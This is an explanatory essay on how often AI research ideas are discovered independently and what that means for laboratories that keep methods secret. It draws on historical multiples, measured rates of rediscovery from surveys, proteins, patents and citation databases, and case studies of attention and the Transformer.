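# Independent and simultaneous discovery in AI research, and what it implies about secrecy

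## What counts as an independent discovery, and why does it matter for secrecy?

Multiple discovery occurs when two or more groups find the same idea or result. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both worked out the calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at evolution by natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray applied for patents on the telephone at almost the same time. Multiple discovery also happens in artificial intelligence (AI) research, where companies leave many of their methods unpublished, partly to stay ahead of competitors. The AI cases bear on how soon a rival will have an idea that a laboratory hides.

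Whether secrecy keeps a rival behind depends on where the rival gets its ideas. A rival that learns them from the first laboratory's papers, products or former staff will fall behind when it loses those sources. But security, however good, will not hold back a rival that would have found the same ideas through its own work.

### What an AI laboratory can hide

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a picture or a passage of text written as numbers, into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. The steps are arranged in layers, each of which multiplies and adds the numbers from the layer before and passes the results on. The multipliers are the network's parameters, or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion of them.

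Training sets these parameters automatically, starting from random values. The network produces an output, and a formula called the loss scores how far that output is from the desired one. The gradient lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The training program shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with fresh examples, often hundreds of thousands of times.

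A language model is a neural network that predicts text. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Its loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.7 if that probability was 50%, and about 4.6 if it was 1%. Pre-training is the first, long round of training on a large general dataset. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset to produce particular behaviour, such as answering questions politely. In reinforcement learning, the network produces its own outputs instead of imitating examples, a scoring rule rewards some of those outputs, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely.

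Researchers measure training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. This gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, which was trained on about 300 billion tokens.

A laboratory can hide a model's trained weights, and it can hide algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods or research findings. Examples include a new arrangement of layers, a better loss, a recipe for choosing data, or the knowledge that some approach keeps improving with scale. Independent discovery threatens only the algorithmic secrets. A method often fits into a few sentences, and anyone who works on the same problem might think of it. A rival may steal weights, but it will never arrive at the same 175 billion numbers independently.

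### Independence, diffusion and delay

A discovery is a multiple if two or more groups make it and a singleton if only one does. A group's discovery is independent if the group had no direct or indirect knowledge of another group's version. Two discoveries can be independent even if both build on the same earlier work. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) gives the example of Yitang Zhang and James Maynard, who made separate advances on the gaps between prime numbers in 2013. Both built on a breakthrough that three other mathematicians had made in 2005. Whitty calls such a breakthrough an "unlocking idea". Hiding the 2005 result would have delayed both later discoveries, while hiding one of the later discoveries would not have prevented the other.

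Contact between discoverers undermines a claim of independence, and the amount of contact varies widely. Takakazu Seki's work on what are now called the Bernoulli numbers was published in Japan in 1712, and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713. Scholars who have looked for a channel between the two mathematical cultures regard these discoveries as truly independent. Joseph Wedderburn and Leonard Dickson also proved the same theorem of algebra within a short time of each other, but they were in close contact and were at the same institution during the critical period. A list of names and dates alone would not show this difference.

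Whether two discoveries are the same is also a matter of judgement, and a historian with a looser standard will find more multiples. In 1971 Stephen Cook, in Toronto, proved that one puzzle about logical formulas is as hard as any problem in a very large class. Leonid Levin, in Moscow, found a result that Whitty describes as only roughly equivalent. The historian Thomas Kuhn thought that the several discoverers of the conservation of energy had brought out, in some disorder, the pieces from which others soon put the theory together, rather than all discovering the same thing.

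Diffusion is the spread of an idea from its discoverer to others, by papers, products, talk, hiring, leaks or theft. (The word has nothing to do here with diffusion models, a kind of image generator.) Ben Cottier studied how GPT-3 and similar models spread, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, and his scheme gives four main routes by which a second group can come to hold a result:

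- Open publication: the first group releases the model, code or method, and the second group takes it.
- Replication: the second group trains its own copy from scratch, aiming to match the original. Cottier counts the attempt as a success if the copy scores within two percentage points of the original on shared tests.
- Incremental research: the second group makes a fairly small change to an existing method and ends up with something comparable or better.
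- Multiple discovery: the second group has the same idea independently, probably from the same earlier work.

Cottier treats multiple discovery as separate from diffusion, since nothing passes from one group to the other. Secrecy stops open publication. It only partly hampers replication and incremental research, because a product on sale shows rivals that something works even when nobody tells them how, which is called the announcement effect. Multiple discovery is the only one of these routes that secrecy does not affect.

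Lag, lead time and counterfactual delay are different measures of time. Suppose laboratory A finds a method in January and publishes it in June, and laboratory B has a working version in September. The lag is the measured time between an advance and a rival's match of it. Here it is eight months from A's discovery or three from A's publication, so a lag means little unless its start and end are stated. For GPT-3, Cottier's figures are seven months until DeepMind had a model at least as good, but 23 months until there was an explicit replica with openly released weights. Lead time is the period in which only A can use the method, here eight months. The counterfactual delay is how much later somebody else would have found the idea if A had not found or disclosed it. The dates don't show this delay, because B may have been a week away from the same idea when A's paper came out, or may never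 have thought of it.

### Are discoveries inevitable?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published "Are inventions inevitable?", a paper listing nearly 150 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made. According to *Social Change*, an early analysis of Ogburn's wider theory, he held that culture gives inventors a stock of materials and concepts, which makes inventions possible and in fact inevitable. An idea is ripe, or "in the air", when several groups have access to its prerequisites.

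In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery* (1961), the American sociologist of science Robert Merton proposed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*), including those that look like singletons. On this view, multiples are the normal case and singletons need a special explanation. In one of his examples, Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unknown at his death, and other people made them again.

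Merton argued that many singletons, discoveries with a single author, would have been multiples if the first publication had not stopped everyone else who was on the way. As evidence, he pointed out that scientists worry a great deal about priority, which would be odd if nobody else were close. The historian Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments. The worry is suggestive, but it shows only what researchers believe about their rivals, and they may be wrong.

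In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), Merton also rejected both the heroic theory, which credits all basic advances to geniuses, and the opposite theory, that things would have gone much the same without them. He thought of a genius as someone whose discoveries others would eventually make again, though it would take many lesser scientists to make them all. For a laboratory with a secret, it matters how long that rediscovery takes. Whitty's mathematical examples include a pair of theorems that Pappus found around the year 300 and Paul Guldin and others found again in the early seventeenth century. This counts as a multiple discovery, even though the gap of thirteen hundred years is longer than any company would need to keep a secret.

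The rival view holds that discoveries depend on particular people. *Final Multiple Discovery* (2026) reports that critics of the multiples theory think it neglects the nature of creativity and the education, focus and passion that individuals bring to their work, and that it leaves real singletons unexplained. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy describes a more concrete case for this view, drawn from research on Soviet mathematics. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built up a school in Moscow that attracted talents such as the young Vladimir Arnold. The United States had no such pair, and American mathematicians did far less in their fields than expected for a community of that size. The ideas were presumably as ripe for discovery in America as in Moscow, so ripeness alone was not enough to produce the work.

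Clancy has a simpler objection to the 1922 list and its successors. The lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often this happens, because their compilers didn't count the ideas that only one person had.

### From multiples to weak secrecy

The argument that AI laboratories gain little by hiding ideas is usually stated briefly, but it has four premises. Three of them need evidence that a list of independent discoveries cannot provide.

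1. Two or more groups have often reached the same idea in AI within a short time.
2. (Needs testing.) The groups were independent.
3. (Needs testing.) The cases on record are typical of ideas in AI, including the ones that laboratories want to hide.
4. Therefore, if one laboratory hides an idea, another will usually find it soon. The counterfactual delay is short.
5. (Needs testing.) Having the idea is enough to use it.
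6. Therefore a laboratory that hides an idea gets only a short lead time.

Suppose a rival would take *d* months to find a laboratory's secret idea by itself, or *l* months to learn of it through a leak, and would then need *b* months to build something that works. If the laboratory keeps the idea secret, its lead is the smaller of *d* and *l*, plus *b*. If it publishes at once, its lead is *b*. Secrecy therefore adds the smaller of *d* and *l* to the lead.

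If the groups were not independent, the near-simultaneous results show only that *l* is small, and *d* could be anything. The lead would be just as short in practice, but the remedy would differ. A laboratory can limit leaks by restricting access, keeping staff longer and saying less at conferences, but it cannot change *d*.

The known cases may not be typical because of selection bias, which arises when the cases we can see differ systematically from those we can't. A hidden idea that nobody else finds leaves no trace in the literature, so the evidence omits the most successful secrets and makes independent discovery look more common than it is. Published singletons make it look rarer, because publication stops the search that might have turned them into multiples. In studies that measure how often separate teams make the same discovery, Clancy finds rates of at most a few per cent for ordinary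 papers, far below Merton's "all", though the rate may well be different for big ideas.

Merton also pointed out that historians know who made a discovery, but usually not how many others worked on the same problem and failed, so nobody knows how many competent searchers it takes to make success likely. He warned that with few searchers, a discovery may become "anything but inevitable". Suppose that each group working on a problem has a one in ten chance of solving it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is 65 per cent with ten groups and 19 per cent with two. Whitty notices something similar in parts of mathematics where a proof requires mastering a very large body of techniques. In 1977 two sets of authors made the same conjecture about colouring graphs, but the 1998 proof needed techniques that only a small and well-coordinated circle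 could handle, and he judges that a simultaneous second proof was very unlikely. Simultaneous discovery may also be unlikely for an AI idea that only shows its worth after a training run costing many millions of dollars.

People often have an idea and don't use it. Merton points to many published findings that everyone else overlooked until somebody made them again. Camille Jordan's treatise of 1870 contained most of a theorem about symmetries that two mathematicians proved independently in 1979. Whitty quotes the mathematician Peter Cameron, who says the theorem was most likely neglected because it was of little use until other results made it valuable. Likewise, having the right idea brings an AI researcher no closer to a product if they lack either the computing power to try it at scale or a reason to pursue it over fifty others.

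This last premise can be false without strengthening the case for secrecy much. If *b* is large because chips are scarce and expensive, the leader has a long lead whether or not it publishes. Secrecy accounts for the extra time only if *b* is large because the know-how for building the thing is unpublished. We can't separate these two causes using a measured lag alone.

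## How often do separate teams make the same discovery?

A list of famous multiples can't show how often they happen, because it leaves out the discoveries that only one team made. The 1922 list of nearly 150 cases would mean a rate of 10% if people had made 1,500 comparable discoveries over the same centuries, and 0.1% if they had made 150,000. Nobody knows which is closer. Compilers also tend to search among famous discoveries, which probably had more people working on them than average. To measure the rate, researchers have to start with a full set of projects, papers or patents and count how many of them somebody else duplicated.

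### Rates from surveys, proteins and patents

Clancy has collected the main attempts to measure this. In the oldest, the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966. Of these, 63% had lost a result to a faster researcher at least once, and 1.2% said this had already happened to their current project. Clancy assumes respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects, which puts the chance of losing a result over a whole project at about 2.5%.

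Structural biology gives a cleaner count. Researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and submit each one to the Protein Data Bank when they finish it, usually in confidence until their paper appears. The databank therefore holds completed work by both the winners and losers of a race. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein examined the years 1999 to 2017 and found that 2.9% of proteins had their shapes worked out independently by more than one team.

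In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues counted new technical terms, assuming that two papers that introduce the same term in the same year probably contain the same idea. Of the 3,488 new terms that stayed in use, 197 (5.6%) first appeared in more than one paper in the same year. Some of those matches came from several papers by one author, so Clancy thinks a rate of 2 to 3% is again plausible.

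Patent records give a much lower figure. Until 2013 US law favoured the first party to invent over the first to apply, so when two groups applied for substantially the same invention, the patent office held a contest called an interference. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Inventors filed some 6.3 million successful applications in roughly the same years, so only about 0.02% of applications faced a rival inventor, even if every interference involved independent inventions.

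Hill and Stein's rate is more than a hundred times the patent rate, and much of the gap probably comes from how each count defines the same discovery. Hill and Stein count two teams as making the same discovery if they work on closely related proteins. The patent count includes two applicants only if they claim the same invention and end up in a formal dispute over it.

### How long an idea stays unfound

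Clancy uses these rates to estimate how likely an idea is to stay undiscovered if its first discoverer drops it. If somebody else has a chance *p* of finding and publishing it each year, the chance that nobody has done so after *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 2 to 3%, an idea has a 54 to 67% chance of staying undiscovered for 20 years. If a project takes two years, and the 2 to 3% chance covers that whole period, the range rises to 74 to 82%. With *p* at 10% a year, the 20-year chance falls to 12%.

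Twenty years is far longer than an AI company needs to keep a secret. If the chance of rediscovery is 10% a year, an idea has an 81% chance of remaining unfound after two years. For the rest of the field to have an even chance of finding it within six months, the annual chance, *p*, would have to be 75%. That would take about thirteen groups working independently, each with a 10% chance per year. So secrecy would give a company almost no advantage only if the rate of rediscovery were far higher than any in these studies.

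The formula also treats *p* as constant, but an idea may become easier to find as knowledge fills in around it, or people may stop looking for it. Clancy looks for evidence in periods when politics cut scientists off from each other. After 1914, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85%. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides and found that they grew less alike each year until the war ended. The scientists had drifted towards different subjects instead of making the same discoveries in parallel. During the Cold War, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, but Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on such problems.

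This suggests that secrecy can itself lower *p*, since a rival who can't see what the leader is working on may work on something else. Secrecy can also cause some duplication. When the US patent office began to disclose applications after 18 months, instead of when it granted the patent, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5 to 15%.

### Important ideas draw more teams

A bigger weakness is that the calculation uses one *p* for every idea. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a paper on each protein would get, using only facts available before a team started work, such as how many papers already dealt with the protein and whether it occurs in humans. Proteins with higher predictions attracted many more teams. The most popular cluster of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median cluster. Papers on proteins with several discoverers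 also got 26 citations in five years, against 17 for the rest.

Other data support the same conclusion. Hagstrom found that highly cited scientists were more likely to report that someone had beaten them to a result. When patent examiners reject a later application as unoriginal, they cite valuable patents more often than less valuable ones, although some of those applicants may have been copying.

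Clancy concludes that important ideas have a good chance of being discovered by several people, provided their importance can be seen in advance. An idea whose importance shows only in retrospect attracts few searchers and may go undiscovered for a very long time. This condition matters a good deal for AI because nobody has a list of the missing training methods, whereas structural biologists can name the proteins whose shapes are still unknown. Every laboratory knows that a cheaper way to train a model would be valuable, but knowing this doesn't help any of them work out where to look. A secret is probably safest if rivals would not have thought the idea worth trying.

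### Multiples in large citation databases

Merton studied 264 multiples, and the psychologist Dean Simonton spent a decade searching manually to collect 1,434. Citation databases cover tens of millions of papers, so several researchers have tried to find multiples in them automatically.

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested a model they attribute to Merton. The model assumes that discoveries are rare, independent events and that every idea has the same average number of discoverers, so the number of discoverers per idea follows a Poisson distribution. If the average is one, about 18% of ideas would have exactly two discoverers, 6% would have three, and fewer than one in a thousand would have six or more.

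To find discoveries made more than once, Li and colleagues used the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on. The index is (*i* − *j*) / (*i* + *j* + *k*), where *i* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but not its references, *j* the number that cite both, and *k* the number that cite only its references. They took 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and an index above 0.2, and counted papers with the same most-cited reference as the same discovery. Papers by Alonzo Church and Alan Turing form one such group, since both reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness results in the 1930s.

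The distribution had a long tail, with a few ideas having far more discoverers than the Poisson model predicts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Merton's cases, Simonton's cases and the Protein Data Bank. This is consistent with Hill and Stein's finding that some proteins attract many teams and most don't. An average rate is therefore a poor guide to how many teams will discover a particular idea.

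Li and colleagues go further and say that the results support Merton's claim that discoveries are inevitable. This doesn't follow, because Merton's and Simonton's collections contain only multiples and so can't show how many breakthroughs had a single discoverer. A shared reference is also weak evidence of a shared discovery, particularly as Li and colleagues state no limit on the time between two papers. It doesn't establish that the work was independent either. One of their examples pairs James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's, but Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model.

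The method is especially unsuited to AI. It leaves out conference papers, where AI researchers publish much of their work. Including them would not have fixed the problem, because "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's language models, has an index of only 0.03 in Li and colleagues' table of breakthroughs.

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) describes a related fault in the index. In 1964 François Englert and Robert Brout proposed a mechanism that gives elementary particles their mass, and Peter Higgs proposed it independently a few weeks later. Englert and Brout's paper scores 0.15 and Higgs's scores −0.27, although both proposed the same mechanism. When one discoverer cites another, later authors tend to cite both, which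 lowers the citing paper's score. Both papers fall below Li and colleagues' threshold of 0.2, so their method would have missed one of the best-known simultaneous discoveries in physics.

Kim and colleagues instead used a program that learns two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each paper from chains of citations. The past vector represents the work a paper draws on, and the future vector represents the work that builds on it. Two papers that send a field in the same direction should have future vectors that point almost the same way. A search for such pairs produced 18,417 candidates.

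They then examined 80 highly cited pairs by hand and judged 64 (80%) to be genuine simultaneous discoveries. Their standard may have been loose. *Measuring Disruption and Simultaneous Discoveries*, their web summary of the work, lists eleven physics and biology papers as simultaneous discoveries by independent teams. But Walter Kohn is an author of both papers in one pair, and in another, Steven Weinberg's paper came six years after Sheldon Glashow's. If Kim and colleagues judged the 80 pairs by the same standard, fewer than 64 may have been independent discoveries.

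### Are multiples rarer in AI?

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, applied Kim and colleagues' method to 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences, between 2017 and 2025. He concludes that simultaneous discoveries are "an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics". He started with pairs of papers from the same year whose future vectors had a cosine of at least 0.9 (a cosine of 1 means they point in the same direction), then applied several filters.

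| Condition, added to those above it | Pairs left |
|---|---|
| Same year, similar future vectors | 483,809 |
| No author in common | 482,850 |
| Each paper has at least three citations from other ICLR papers | 334 |
| Each paper belongs to an identifiable topic | 162 |
| Both papers belong to the same topic | 4 |

The citation filter removes nearly all the pairs, and the fall from 483,809 to 162 mostly reflects how sparse the citation data are. Huang had good reason to use the filter, because a future vector means little when hardly anyone has cited the paper. The two most similar pairs in the raw pool joined unrelated papers, such as one on networks with taxonomies and one on least-squares regression. But the filter also removes any real multiple in which one paper has few citations from within ICLR.

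Huang's later check on the surviving pairs also can't be identifying shared discoveries. A pair passes if neither paper cites the other and at least a fifth of the papers citing the less-cited one also cite its partner. Of the 162 pairs, 115 pass, but only four of the 162 share a topic, so at least 111 of the passing pairs are on different topics. Huang reports one confirmed pair on the same topic. One paper is about learning which lengths determine whether a robot can fit objects together, and the other presents a benchmark for safe manipulation with robot hands. Judging by their titles, these are not the same discovery either.

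Huang's rule excludes pairs that cite each other, which is strange for AI, where authors who learn of a rival's paper late often cite it as concurrent work. Kim and colleagues designed their method partly for teams that make a discovery independently and then cite each other. Still, the rule can't explain Huang's low count, because he applied it after the filters that left four pairs, and it rejected only 7 of the 80 most similar candidates.

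The restriction to one conference probably matters more. If the second paper goes to another conference, or is only posted online, the pair is missing from the data. If each of two papers with the same idea has a one in four chance of going to ICLR, both will go there only one time in sixteen, and the same-year condition removes some of those pairs. Ideas that companies never published are also missing.

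The comparison with physics is invalid because Kim and colleagues did not measure how common multiples are in physics. Their 80% is the share of inspected candidates that they accepted. Huang's closest equivalent is only slightly lower, at 76%, the share of his 80 most similar pairs that pass his check. His 0.20% is instead the share of the whole raw pool that passes. His data therefore don't show whether multiples are less common in AI than in physics, more common, or about as common.

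Even so, Huang's main explanation for his result is plausible. AI researchers post preprints (papers made public before peer review) well ahead of conference deadlines, so a group halfway to the same idea can read one, cite it and turn its own work into a follow-up. The two projects then appear in the literature as a discovery and an extension. Huang also suggests that research topics change so quickly that one paper becomes the accepted predecessor before both reach a conference, and that some papers look alike only because they target the same benchmark.

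If preprints often had this effect, one might expect many of the candidate pairs to cite each other. Few do, but this is weak evidence against the idea because so many of the candidates are unrelated papers. If Huang is right, preprints turn discoveries that several teams would have made into discoveries made by only one, as Merton thought first publications do. This would make secrecy look more effective than it is.

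## Were attention and skip connections invented more than once?

Citation databases can't show how common independent discoveries of the same idea are in AI, so the evidence has to come from individual cases. Attention controls which parts of its input a network draws on at each step. A skip connection carries a signal past one or more layers unchanged. Nearly every current language model contains both, and the papers, their dates and some of the inventors' own accounts are public. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist whose group in Munich worked on related problems in 1991, claims priority for the ideas behind both.

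### Neural translation at three institutions

Until about 2013, machine translation systems consisted of many separately tuned parts. Neural networks usually only supplied one of the scores or re-ranked the candidate translations. The encoder-decoder replaced these parts with a single network. The encoder reads the source sentence and turns it into a vector, and the decoder writes the translation one word at a time, using that vector and the words it has already written. Both halves are usually recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence item by item and update a vector called the hidden state at each step. If *xₜ* is the current word, the new state is *hₜ* = *f*(*xₜ*, *hₜ₋₁*). In the simplest design, the decoder receives only the encoder's last hidden state.

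Nal Kalchbrenner and Phil Blunsom, at Oxford, published a translator of this general kind in October 2013. Kyunghyun Cho, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, most of them in Montreal, followed in June 2014, and Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google in September 2014. Google's version became known as sequence-to-sequence learning. The three groups' papers share no authors. The fourth paper usually listed with them, which introduced attention, also came from the Montreal group. Its first author, Dzmitry Bahdanau, wrote it with Cho and Bengio, and the published version of the June paper lists him too.

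The Google paper cites both the Oxford and the Montreal work, but Google's team had probably done most of its own work before Montreal's preprint appeared, since the conference it submitted to closed within days of the preprint, in early June 2014. Both teams could read the Oxford paper, so this is probably a multiple with a shared source, like the two results on prime gaps. The groups weren't isolated, though. Bahdanau later recalled that Montreal rushed out its September paper because it knew Google was somewhat ahead.

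The idea was also older than any of them. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio's *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) lists a 1997 paper by Mikel Forcada and Ramón Ñeco among the proposals to translate this way. Neural translation did not come close to the best conventional systems until seventeen years after that paper.

### Attention as a weighted average

The encoder's vector has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. The Montreal group found that translations got rapidly worse as sentences grew longer, and suspected that this fixed-length bottleneck was the cause. In one example, the source sentence was about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The encoder-decoder's translation began well, but by the end it had made the right depend on the doctor's state of health.

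Bahdanau and colleagues kept a separate vector *hⱼ* for every source word instead of one for the sentence. They called these vectors annotations. Each describes a word together with its surroundings, because one recurrent network reads the sentence forwards, another reads it backwards, and the annotation joins their states. Before the decoder writes word *i*, it does three things:

1. A small network scores each annotation against the decoder's current state *sᵢ₋₁*, giving *eᵢⱼ* = *a*(*sᵢ₋₁*, *hⱼ*).
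2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one: *αᵢⱼ* = exp(*eᵢⱼ*) / Σₖ exp(*eᵢₖ*).
3. The decoder receives the weighted average of the annotations, *cᵢ* = Σⱼ *αᵢⱼhⱼ*.

Suppose three source words have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first numbers in the three annotations are 10, 20 and 30, the first number in the weighted average is about 14.2. The decoder's state is different for the next output word, so the scores and the average change too.

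Every step in this calculation is smooth, so the gradient passes back through the weights to the scoring network. Training can therefore teach the network which words to weight most heavily, without anyone marking which French word corresponds to which English one.

Bahdanau and colleagues trained models with and without attention on the same English and French sentences and compared them by BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. With training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the score from 17.8 to 26.8. An attention model trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, which was higher than the model without attention trained on sentences of up to 50. Longer training raised the best attention model's score to 28.5, below the 33.3 of Moses, a conventional phrase-based system. On sentences without unknown words, that attention model scored slightly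 higher than Moses, 36.2 against 35.6.

### Where Bahdanau got the idea

In December 2024 Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, published an email from Bahdanau explaining how the idea of attention came about. Bahdanau was an intern in Bengio's laboratory and doubted that one vector could hold a whole sentence. He first imagined two cursors, one moving through the source and the other through the translation, with the program summing over all their possible paths. Cho recognised this as equivalent to an existing model by Alex Graves, a specialist in recurrent networks. The design was also too much to build in the five weeks left of the internship.

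Bahdanau then tried cursors that moved in step, which worked to some extent, and finally let the decoder learn where to put its cursor. He traced the last idea partly to translation exercises at school, where his eyes had moved back and forth between the two texts. Cho gives a consistent account in SuperDataScience's *Attention, World Models and the Future of AI, with Prof. Kyunghyun Cho*. He recalls that Bahdanau arrived one morning with the idea and explained it step by step on paper, and Cho says he sensed at once that it would work.

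These are memories from years later, and both men have an interest in the story. But the email includes details that make the idea look less original, which makes it more credible. Bahdanau said he might have read Graves's handwriting paper after Cho's remark, and the 2014 paper discusses Graves's work as a similar approach.

That handwriting paper, from August 2013, describes a network that turns typed text into pen strokes. At each step the network computes a soft window, which is an average of the characters weighted by a few bell-shaped curves. The curves can only move forwards through the text, which suits handwriting but not translation, where word order changes between languages. The network also sets the weights by position, without comparing its state with each character. Bahdanau and colleagues added that comparison and let the network move backwards through the text.

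### The other attention mechanisms of 2014

Two more systems with a similar mechanism appeared in October 2014. Jason Weston, Sumit Chopra and Antoine Bordes, at Facebook, published Memory Networks, which store sentences and score each one against a question. The program uses only the sentence with the highest score, whereas Bahdanau's would have taken a weighted average of them all. Picking a single sentence passes no useful gradient back to the scores, so the training data needed labels showing which sentences contained the answer. In March 2015, a Facebook team replaced this selection step with a weighted average.

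The Neural Turing Machine, by Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka at DeepMind, came much closer. It joins a network to a table of numbers that serves as its memory. To read from the table, the network produces a query vector, compares it with every row, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and takes the weighted average of the rows. (It can also shift the weights along the table.) Bahdanau thought this was exactly his idea, reached from a different motive. The paper didn't show a practical use, since it tested the machine on small artificial tasks such as copying and sorting sequences.

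Montreal's paper appeared on 1 September and DeepMind's on 20 October, so Montreal can't have taken the idea from the published Neural Turing Machine. DeepMind could have read Montreal's paper first, but seven weeks is a short time to design, train and write up such a system, and Graves had a natural starting point in his own soft window. The two discoveries were probably independent of each other, though both groups knew Graves's 2013 paper.

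This is good evidence that secrecy would have delayed attention only briefly. If Montreal had kept it secret, a laboratory owned by Google would still have made the central operation public within two months, while another Google team was working on translation. Bahdanau himself believed that someone else would have discovered the idea before much longer, once hardware was fast enough for people to take deep learning seriously.

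### Image captions in the autumn of 2014

The encoder-decoder soon led to a larger cluster of similar work, on image captioning. If the encoder is a network trained to recognise objects in pictures, the decoder can write a caption instead of a translation. In early October, Baidu and the University of California, Los Angeles, posted a captioning system that joined an image network to a recurrent one. Groups at Toronto, Google and Berkeley posted theirs in November, and Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li at Stanford posted their paper in early December, although the press had already covered it. Microsoft also had a captioning system in November, but it detected likely words in a picture and then assembled sentences from them.

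The appearance of captioning systems from five groups in about nine weeks is a less striking multiple than it looks, because most of what the groups needed had already reached them by diffusion. Google's system was a small step from its own earlier work. Vinyals, who had co-written Google's translation paper, was first author on its captioning paper, which replaced the sentence encoder with an image network. The other groups could read the translation papers, use the same published image networks and train on the same captioned photographs. All five may well have worked without knowing about each other's captioning systems.

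The dates are also close partly because a major computer vision conference had its deadline in mid-November. The Google, Berkeley, Stanford and Microsoft papers all appeared there the next year. A deadline makes projects that are months apart come out in the same week, so preprint dates can be much closer together than the dates when the teams had their ideas.

Attention reached image captioning in early 2015, in a paper whose authors included Cho and Bengio from Montreal and several of the Toronto captioning researchers. The author list alone shows that the idea spread by collaboration.

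### Which part of the Transformer was new?

In the first attention models, a decoder attended to the words of a source sentence. In self-attention, each word attends to the other words of its own sentence. Jianpeng Cheng, Li Dong and Mirella Lapata, at Edinburgh, added self-attention to a recurrent network in January 2016, so that the network could use all the earlier words when processing each new one. In June 2016 Ankur Parikh and three colleagues, most of them at Google, compared pairs of sentences using attention and ordinary layers, without a recurrent network. In one version they also used self-attention within each sentence.

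The Transformer, which Ashish Vaswani and seven colleagues at Google published in June 2017, belongs to the same line of work. Jakob Uszkoreit was an author of both Google papers, so his involvement shows continuity within one company, not a multiple discovery. Gundersen (2025) writes in *A History of Large Language Models* that Vaswani and his colleagues did not invent attention but built an architecture that was in some sense "all attention".

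In a Transformer, the network computes three vectors for each word: a query, a key and a value. It scores a word's query against every key, turns the scores into weights with a softmax, and uses them to average the values. Each layer does this several times in parallel, with different parameters, so that a word can attend to several things at once. Ordinary layers and skip connections surround each attention step, and numbers added to the word vectors record word order. Since processing a word doesn't require the previous word's hidden state, the network can process all the words of a training sentence together.

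Other groups also built translators without recurrent layers. Kalchbrenner, by then at DeepMind, published one in October 2016, and Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published another in May 2017, a month before the Transformer. Both used convolutions, which combine each word with a few neighbours and need many layers to connect distant words. Facebook's system also had attention from decoder to encoder, skip connections and a code for word order. Only the Transformer used self-attention for all the mixing of information between words, in both the encoder and the decoder.

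The closest candidate for a second invention of the Transformer appeared in September 2017, when Tao Shen and colleagues published a sentence encoder that used attention without recurrence or convolution. They compared it with the Transformer's attention, so they knew of Google's paper and their system can't count as independent. They may have already been working on the idea when that paper came out, or they may have started from it. A company deciding what to hide would find it hard to draw a lesson from this case. Several groups wanted to get rid of recurrence and had all the parts that the Transformer used, but the record doesn't show whether the next group to combine them would have needed three months or three years.

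### Schmidhuber's fast weights

Schmidhuber's claim to the Transformer rests on a design that he described in a 1991 report and a 1992 article. In it, a slow network learns by ordinary training and, while it runs, keeps rewriting the weights of a second, fast network. The slow network emits two vectors, *k* and *v*, and the program adds their outer product to the fast weights. (An outer product is a table containing every entry of *v* multiplied by every entry of *k*.)

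If *k* is (1, 0) and *v* is (3, 5), the outer product puts 3 and 5 in the table's first column and zeros in the second. A second pair, with *k* = (0, 1) and *v* = (7, 2), fills the second column. Multiplying the table by (1, 0) then returns (3, 5), and multiplying it by (0, 1) returns (7, 2). The query (0.5, 0.5) returns (5, 3.5), halfway between the two stored values.

This resembles attention, and Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved how far the resemblance goes. If attention uses the product of key and query directly as the weight, without the softmax, its output is

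Σⱼ *vⱼ*(*kⱼ* · *q*) = (Σⱼ *vⱼkⱼ*ᵀ)*q* = *Wq*.

The left side is a sum of values weighted by how well their keys match the query. The right side uses *W*, a table built up from outer products, as in 1991. Apart from a scaling factor, the two calculations are the same.

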